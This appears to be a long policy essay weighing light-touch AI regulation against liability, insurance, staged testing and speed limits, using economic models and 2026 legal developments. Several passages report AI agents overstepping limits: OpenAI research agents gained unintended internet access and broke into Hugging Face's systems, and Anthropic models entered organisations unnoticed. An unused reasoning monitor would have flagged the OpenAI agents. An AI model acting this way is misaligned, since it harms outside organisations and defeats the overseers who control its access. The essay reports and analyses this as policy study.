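A requirement to measure harms would be an AI-specific duty, but a light one, since it wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a product. Without those measurements, neither supporters nor opponents of light-touch regulation can show how large the harms are.

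### Whether reputation makes developers careful

Supporters of light-touch regulation reply that companies have reasons to prevent accidents, even ones that hurt only outsiders. An accident can damage a company's reputation, drive customers away and make good staff leave. In the model, these pressures raise the share of the harm the firm bears. Raising that share from a tenth to a half would save $64 million, almost as much as a perfect rule would.

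OpenAI's behaviour after the July intrusion fits this well. Other AI executives pressed it for details within days. OpenAI at first promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published a long technical account on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price.

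In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The two pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, slightly less than the 30 days that the federal framework allows for government access. They suggest that OpenAI cares about outsiders, or at least about what people think of it.

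But OpenAI had a reputation to protect before July too. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents getting unintended internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how serious it was.

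OpenAI's protections were strongest in the products its customers used. In a later test, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had left such protections off to measure what the models could do. That was a reasonable aim, but monitoring the agents would hardly have interfered with the measurement. The July intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customer data, so customers had little reason of their own to leave.

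Staff are also an uncertain check. They can warn outsiders or resign, but if their company is about to sell shares, bad publicity could lose them a lot of money. A former OpenAI employee told Forlini that friends still at the company had become reluctant to discuss the incident.

Voluntary safety frameworks do not fill the gap. Since 2023, large developers have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI had one in July but still tested its models without safeguards it used for the public. A company can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI's 2025 version lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

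Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* compares this approach with two decades of self-regulation by online platforms, which it blames for invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation. The comparison is fairest for harms that build slowly and are spread widely, because they are hard to trace to one company. Companies' concern for their reputation should do much more to prevent a break-in that makes headlines around the world.

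Even then, a developer may act only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Its September pause came after another research model gained limited internet access despite safeguards the company had added over the summer. A spokesperson told Mills that training would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge when they were good enough.

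## Whether liability and insurance can replace rules in advance

Besides relying on reputation, supporters of light-touch regulation expect courts to make a developer pay when its AI hurts someone. If courts did this reliably, rules in advance would add little but delay and paperwork.

### Four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year, compares lawsuits with safety regulation as ways to control a danger. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, uses four tests:

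- Do companies or the government know more about the risk?
- Could the company pay for all the harm it might do?
- Would it face a lawsuit if it did harm?
- Which system costs less to run?

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. AI includes both kinds of risk. A driverless taxi that hits a cyclist passes all four tests, while other uses of AI do less well. The taxi's operator knows its cars better than any official and can afford the damages, the victim knows whom to sue, and the courts have long experience with road accidents.

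Developers generally know more about their models than governments do, which favours liability over rules set in advance. Liability's advantage is greatest when it is strict, meaning that a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The court then only has to measure the harm, and the company works out which precautions are worthwhile.

But Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that most accident law uses negligence instead, under which a company pays only if it took too little care. A court must then decide how much care was enough, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a safety rule, although the court has a real accident to study. A company that took enough care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how widely to release a model.

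Developers' knowledge is limited too. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. A government with classified intelligence may know more than developers do about some dangers, such as hacking by foreign states.

Many victims of AI would never sue. Someone who loses money to a fake video usually can't tell which model made it, and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Shavell suggests raising damages to make up for the harms that companies don't pay for. If a company pays for only one in five of the harms it causes, each award should be five times the harm. A court could apply this only if it knew roughly what share of harms went unpaid.

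Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because nobody pays for a lawsuit until someone is hurt, whereas an annual audit costs money every year. But lawsuits are slow. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reports that the large American cases over medical devices lasted about seven years on average. A frontier developer would replace its model many times during such a case.

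### Companies that cannot pay

Ability to pay is the hardest of the four tests for AI to meet. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion, even if it does $10 billion of damage, so it acts as if it bears only a tenth of that harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In the earlier model of under-spending on safety, it would spend $23 million on precautions instead of the ideal $46 million.

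A negligence rule can work better than strict liability here, because a company that takes enough care pays no damages. Suppose the courts in the same model require 46 million dollars of precautions. The company with 1 billion dollars would still ignore the standard, because spending 23 million and risking its assets costs it only 33 million on average. But a company with more than about 3.7 billion would comply, even though 3.7 billion would cover only 37 per cent of the possible harm.

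The largest developers could pay for a 10-billion-dollar accident. BP has paid more than 60 billion dollars over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and survived. A start-up with a powerful model but little revenue could not pay for a 10-billion-dollar accident.

If a disaster is large enough, no company can pay the full damages, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At 10 million dollars per death, the harm would be 10 trillion dollars, and a company worth 500 billion could pay at most a twentieth of it. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse.

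Shavell discusses several remedies. A government could require a minimum level of assets, though this would exclude small companies whose products are worth the risk. It could tax expected harm, which works only if someone can estimate that harm. It could also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the risk. For AI, that party might be a cloud company that rents computing power to a start-up. Liability would give the cloud company a reason to check the start-up's safety practices. Compulsory insurance is another option, but it can backfire.

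### Punitive damages for near misses

After an extreme catastrophe there may be no company left to pay, no court to order payment, and no survivors to receive it, so the threat of a lawsuit does nothing to prevent the worst outcomes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be central to AI governance, accepts this. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such outcomes, and proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

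Suppose a weakness in a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, but no court could collect 10 trillion dollars in damages afterward. Suppose the same weakness also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident that ends in court. If the court then adds 10 billion dollars in punitive damages, the developer would pay 1 billion dollars of them on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

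This follows the same logic as multiplying damages when some cases escape liability, since a catastrophe always escapes it. But the award depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the award should be 100 billion dollars. An award that large could bankrupt many developers, which brings back the problem of companies that cannot pay.

American law would also have to change a great deal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did 5 million dollars of damage, a ratio of nine to one would allow 45 million, less than half a per cent of the 10 billion needed. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing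 a company for harm to people outside the case, and that includes everyone a catastrophe might have killed.

A developer could also avoid the damages by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, with larger awards for larger reductions. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would need evidence about how AI systems fail that researchers don't yet have. Weil recognises this, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* invites researchers to help provide that evidence.

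Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a gap-filler until governments regulate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. That argument is strong when a company can pay for the harm it causes. For catastrophes, the gap-filler view seems closer to the truth, at least until courts are allowed to award damages as large as Weil's proposal requires.

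People also can't easily sue before a disaster. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports doubts among lawyers about such suits. If a judge did order a developer to stop, the order would work much like regulation, except that it would have come from a private plaintiff's suit rather than an agency.

### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reasons to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, require safety measures, or refuse to cover them. Unlike a regulator, it loses money if it gets the risk wrong. But insurance also makes the insured company less careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard.

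*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these effects against each other for frontier AI. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.) Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers have sometimes achieved this by enforcing safety codes and paying for safety research. In other industries, they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that protects a company in court without making anyone safer.

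In the model of safety spending, the effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. Suppose the company with 1 billion dollars must buy full cover for a 10-billion-dollar accident. If the insurer can see the company's precautions and sets the premium to match, the company spends the ideal 46 million dollars on safety. If the insurer can't see them and charges a fixed premium, the company has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Expected harm is then 1 billion dollars, compared with 100 million if the company had no insurance. Shavell points out that when insurers can't observe precautions, it can be better to ban liability insurance.

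Companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy full liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim is mostly paying to cover $90,000 they could never have lost.

Trout expects insurance to add little for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can already take their business elsewhere. It could do much more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns. Having a single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around for the least scrutiny. A mutual would also give each developer a financial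 reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Compulsory insurance is hardly light-touch regulation, though. If a developer needs cover to operate, an insurer's refusal has the same effect as a refused licence. The main difference is that a private insurer with its own money at stake makes the decision.

So far, parts of the insurance industry have moved away from AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Insurers worry most that thousands of businesses might rely on the same model, so that one fault could lead to thousands of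 claims at once.

Developers' own insurance also looks small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to 300 million dollars against new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even 300 million dollars would cover only 3 per cent of a 10-billion-dollar loss.

Governments could make insurance compulsory. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, but this did not become law. The closest working example is American nuclear power. Each large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund,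 which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, so the public still carries the risk of larger losses.

### The law in late 2026

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. If it is, a victim can win a product liability case by showing that the design was defective, often without proving that the company was careless. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot's design after her son's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

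Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, particularly for children. Iowa also brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A Californian court is handling many of the private suits against OpenAI together.

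Legal claims about misleading statements are easier to prove than claims about what caused a death, but they give a company a weaker reason to be safe, because a developer could respond by promising less instead of making its product safer.

Harm that users do to others raises a further difficulty. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts widely accept this argument, liability will do little to make developers guard against criminal use.

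In 2025 senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

Other lawmakers want safe harbours, which protect a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from many claims over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if they publish details of how their models work. California's bill SB 813 would have given a legal defence to developers certified by private safety bodies.

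A safe harbour gives a company a reason to follow a standard but weakens its reason to do more. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using lawsuits and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risks and companies don't pay for all the harm they cause. Rogers's finding that injuries fell once device makers lost their legal defence is consistent with this. A safe harbour that asks only for published documents could leave the public with both weak regulation and weak liability.

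The EU has gone further in treating software as a product. Its revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. A victim must show a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. A company can also be liable for failing to supply a security update (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent its parliament a bill.

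The directive leaves large gaps. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

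The debate has since reopened. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring AI liability rules back. A Green member told colleagues that when a phone charger explodes at home, "we never call it innovative". In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new law.

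### What liability does to invention

Liability can discourage new products as well, sometimes from companies that did nothing wrong. The clearest evidence comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied one of the materials. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of many kinds of implant, including heart valves and other devices unrelated to the lawsuits.

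*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by 35 per cent, a figure cited in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). A 2019 draft of Galasso and Luo's paper, which explains the method in detail, gave 36 per cent. They excluded jaw and breast implants because demand for those might have fallen anyway. They also found that American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could still buy from foreign suppliers.

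Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later.

Like DuPont, a frontier developer supplies one general-purpose input to thousands of smaller companies. If a health start-up's app injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients will look for someone richer to sue. The developer might respond by barring medical uses of its model, and Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business. A developer that expected to earn a large share of its revenue from health care would have more reason to stay and make its model safer.

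Liability doesn't always reduce invention. Two earlier studies found that greater liability was associated with more research spending or more patents, probably because companies looked for safer designs. Galasso and Luo studied 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and found that a firm facing a major lawsuit became about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category concerned. Patenting did not slow, applications recovered soon after the case ended, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. But the fall in applications lasted about seven years, which is a substantial delay and should be counted in the net benefit of any regime that relies on lawsuits.

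## Learning by releasing and learning before release

Courts and regulators can respond only to harms that somebody knows about, and the harms of a new technology are often discovered late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

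Supporters of light-touch regulation tend to answer that early release reveals problems sooner. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that AI's risks are real but "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

The history of CFCs, a family of gases once common in refrigerators, is a warning against relying on use to reveal harm. CFCs went on sale around 1930 as a safe alternative to poisonous coolants. More than 40 years of use did not reveal the problem before two chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, but scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s.

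Whether early release is wise therefore depends on whether wide use reveals harms that research would miss, and on whether the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the product.

### Releasing a product to learn about it

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a simple two-period model of this choice. If everyone uses an AI product, it brings a benefit of b in each period. With probability p, the product is harmful and also does harm of d in each period. Suppose b is 1, d is 3, and a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 times the same benefit in the first.

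If nobody can learn anything, releasing the product is worth 1 − 3p per period, where p is the probability of harm. This is positive when p is below 0.33.

Now suppose that releasing the product to everyone reveals whether it is harmful, and that the developer can withdraw it. In the second period, people keep the product only if it is safe, so:

**Value of a reversible release = (1 − 3p) + 0.9(1 − p)**

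This is positive for any p below 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. At p = 0.4, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the chance that the product proves safe is worth 0.54 in the second. It can therefore make sense to accept an expected loss at first, purely to find out whether the product is safe.

If the release is permanent, the regulator has a reason to limit how many people get the product. Let x be the share of people who get it in the first period, and suppose the chance of discovering a harmful product's danger is also x. If nobody discovers any harm, everyone gets the product in the second period. If somebody does, the existing users are stuck with it but the rest are spared. Then:

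**Value of a permanent release = x(1 − 3p) + 0.9[(1 − 3p) + 2px(1 − x)]**

The last term is the value of learning. It is the chance of discovering the harm, px, times the share of people the discovery spares, 1 − x, times the net harm each of them avoids, 2. This value is zero if x is 0, because nobody discovers the harm, or if x is 1, because nobody is left to protect.

The value is highest at x = (1 − 1.2p)/(3.6p), or at full release if that formula gives more than 1. Full release is therefore best only if p is below 0.21. At p = 0.25, the best policy is to release the product to about 78 per cent of people. Above about 0.37, it is best not to release the product at all. (A 2024 draft of the paper prints formulas that would give 0.90 instead of 0.49 and 0.42 instead of 0.37, but they don't follow from its payoffs.)

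The size of the differences matters more than the exact limits. At p = 0.25, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Wait one period without learning, then release permanently to everyone | 0.23 |
| Release permanently to everyone | 0.48 |
| Release permanently to 78% of people, then decide about the rest | 0.50 |
| Release reversibly to everyone | 0.93 |

Choosing exactly the right share of users to get the product first adds only 0.02, while being able to withdraw it adds more than 0.4. In this example, a government would do far more good by making releases easier to undo than by fine-tuning that share. A delay in which nobody learns anything loses more than half the value of a permanent release.

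### What laboratories can find

Delaying release can be worthwhile if researchers use the time to find the harm without releasing anything, which Gans calls lab learning. Suppose a laboratory has a probability q of detecting the danger of a harmful product during the first period. If release is reversible, this doesn't affect the first decision, because the developer can release the product and still withdraw it if the laboratory finds a problem. If release is permanent, releasing at once is best only when p is below 1/(3 + 1.8q).

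The table gives the highest probability of harm at which it is best to release the product to everyone straight away.

| How society finds the harm | Reversible release | Permanent release |
|---|---|---|
| It can't | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wide use | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| A laboratory that detects half of harmful products | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The case for light-touch regulation is strongest when use is the only good way to learn about a product and the developer can withdraw it. If a release is permanent and laboratory tests are informative, the case for waiting is at its strongest. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says that those who want a pause must explain what anyone would learn during it.

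Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when their conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines, and less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A test can measure whether a chatbot answers schoolwork correctly, but it can't easily show whether a generation of students who have the chatbot will stop studying, or will learn more because each has a tutor. Misinformation and job losses raise the same difficulty.

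Some of the most serious dangers are easier to test for. Before any customer uses a model, its developer can test whether it can break into computers, and the federal framework relies on such tests. But a laboratory test can cause harm, as one did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The model's assumptions also favour early release, because wide use is certain to reveal the harm and the regulator then withdraws the product at once. If wide use led to the withdrawal of only half of harmful products, the limit for a reversible release would fall from 0.49 to 0.40. If wide use revealed nothing, the limit would fall to 0.33.

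We often learn very little from a product's use, as with stents in Europe or the intrusions by Anthropic's models that victims failed to notice. Mandatory incident reporting lets us learn more from release without delaying it, so anyone who defends light-touch regulation because we learn about harm through release has good reason to support it.

### When time does the teaching

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about AI's dangers as time passes, regardless of how many people use it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which the damage it does is at least as large as its output. Some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none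 is coming.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when:

**N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(r − g_O) + (k − 1)N/(r − g_N)]**

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and these outputs grow at rates g_N and g_O. The discount rate is r. A disaster is coming with probability p, and if it is, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. The probability that the sector can't switch back is η, and the yearly damage is k times the new technology's output.

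The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output and also suffers any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would get stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. The economy takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Solving their condition for individual sectors gives more detail:

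| Sector | Best time to adopt, 2.6% growth | Best time to adopt, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Least harmful (damage equal to output) | 18 years | 9 years |
| Middle (three times output) | 35 years | 48 years |
| Most harmful (five times output) | 43 years | 59 years |

Faster growth brings adoption forward in the safest sector but delays it in the more dangerous ones. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows faster too. The other is that when growth is close to the discount rate, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Permanent damage then counts for about 71 times the first year's damage if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 per cent. A few years' delay loses only a small share of the benefits, because they also continue far into the future.

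This result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If a stuck sector could switch back after ten years, the most harmful sector should adopt the technology after about 18 years with slower growth and 10 years with faster growth. Faster growth would then again favour faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth favours adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

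There seem to be few uses of AI that a sector could never abandon. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even if they learn that students are worse off. Removing them might well take a school system ten years, but "never" seems too strong. Permanence is a more natural assumption for a dangerous capability that has spread around the world.

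Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-written disinformation that damages democracy, so one of the most harmful uses might come first. A uniform tax across sectors can't correct the order. A government can do better than no regulation by temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors and leaving the others free to use it.

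That policy is light in most areas and strict in a few, and it requires the government to know roughly where the dangers are. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point. He accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse, but proposes small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage.

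### Testing in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues ask who should set the size of such an experiment. If a developer had to pay for any harm, it could set the size itself, but this works badly when the developer is more optimistic than everyone else.

Suppose a product would earn 10 million dollars and might do 100 million dollars of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20 per cent, so it expects 20 million dollars of harm. The developer thinks the chance is 5 per cent. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the developer expects to pay only 5 million dollars, so it releases the product. Unlike a judgment-proof company, this developer can pay in full, but the threat of damages doesn't deter it because it sincerely believes the risk is low.

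The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This can work for the final release but is a poor way to set the size of a test. An optimistic developer expects the test to end in approval, so it values the test more and wants to include more people.

In one version of the model, the probability that a test reveals the danger is the square root of the share of the population tested. The best share to test is then (R/2)², where R is the expected benefit per person of what the test might teach, divided by the expected loss per person tested. A regulator that puts R at 0.4 wants to test the product on 4 per cent of people, while a developer who puts R at 0.8 wants to test it on 16 per cent.

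A tax high enough to bring that developer down to 4 per cent would push a less optimistic one below 4 per cent. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer, but it doesn't know what each one believes. If it asked, developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries, because in the model a more pessimistic developer pays a lower tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release immediately. Otherwise it limits how many people the product can be tested on, then approves or withdraws it depending on the results. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they all test on as many people as the limit allows. The regulator therefore gets the test size it wants without knowing what any developer believes.

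The policy is only as good as the regulator's estimates, because the model uses them to measure everyone's welfare. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it will block good products, and this will appear as a success in the model. Bryan and Teodoridis give reason to worry about this with their examples of regulators who backed the wrong precautions. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that industry might capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could reduce innovation.

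*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) favours a lighter approach. In its model, developers choose between two kinds of technology, and liability after harm works better in many cases than restrictions in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two sides mostly agree about those risks. But even experts disagree widely about the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called such fears overblown.

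### A speed limit

A regulator could also keep adjusting its limit as evidence comes in, instead of deciding only twice. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by waiting, but can't reverse an expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm than society does or gains more from success.

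Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period. For example, a regulator might allow a million users in the first three months and five million in the next three, unless evidence of serious harm appears. A company pays no tax or penalty if it stays under the cap.

The cap works because the company is always keener to expand than society. If the company stays below the cap, it must have seen something worrying or be waiting for more information, and society would want it to be at least as cautious. If the company wants to go faster, the regulator can't tell whether it has good evidence or is willing to gamble, so the cap holds it back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the company learns and however keen it is to expand.

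In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) warn that a company may become slightly more confident that its technology is safe each time nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its technology is harmful, and lowers this to 28 per cent after a year without problems. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, that may be enough for it to expand, but not enough for everyone else to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a simple tax the company can keep expanding until the losses are extremely large, whereas a hard limit stops it.

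A regulator would also have reason to stick to the speed limit later. If it instead threatened to ban a technology forever after one accident, it would probably back down if new evidence showed the accident was a fluke, and companies would expect this. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon.

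However, a rule that does best in the worst case can forgo large benefits in more likely cases. The theory also leaves open how high the limit should be and whether it should apply to users, computing power, the tasks a model may perform or something else. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training more powerful models seemed premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Evidence of this kind should affect how quickly an adaptive limit rises, although the intrusion doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

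### Withdrawing a hosted model

Most people use the leading AI models through the developer's own servers, so the developer can easily switch them off. The US government tested this in June 2026, days after Anthropic launched two models. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was open to all users, while only selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5.

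The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Willison (2026) was running a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

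The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model in an evening, and a government can reverse a mistaken withdrawal almost as easily. If the order was a mistake, the direct harm to most users was 19 days with an older model, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was a mistake, because the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

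This withdrawal was close to the easiest possible, because the models were only days old and so few businesses could have come to depend on them. If hospitals had spent two years building their procedures around Fable 5, switching it off in an evening could have harmed patients, and a government might have hesitated to order it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies even to products that can be switched off.

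Switching off a model also can't undo what people have already done with it. Thieves still have the files they used it to steal, and a criminal who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. Gans's reversible case applies only if the harm stops when the use stops. This is roughly true of bad medical advice, but much less true of help with a cyberattack.

### Project Glasswing

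In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as a real example of the testing they model. They add that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

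The project shows that a developer will sometimes do this without being legally required to, which supports the light-touch position. The federal framework takes a similar approach, with a period of government access followed by release to trusted partners. But in both cases the developer can decide whether to wait and for how long. Guerreiro and colleagues' model predicts that developers will run some tests voluntarily, but will include too many people in them and will sometimes release a product even when the results suggest it is harmful.

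Glasswing also differs from the test in the model in what can be learned from it. Its partners were mainly expected to find and fix flaws in important software, so they could learn a lot about the AI's hacking ability. They could learn much less about how millions of ordinary people would use it, because skilled security teams are not typical users.

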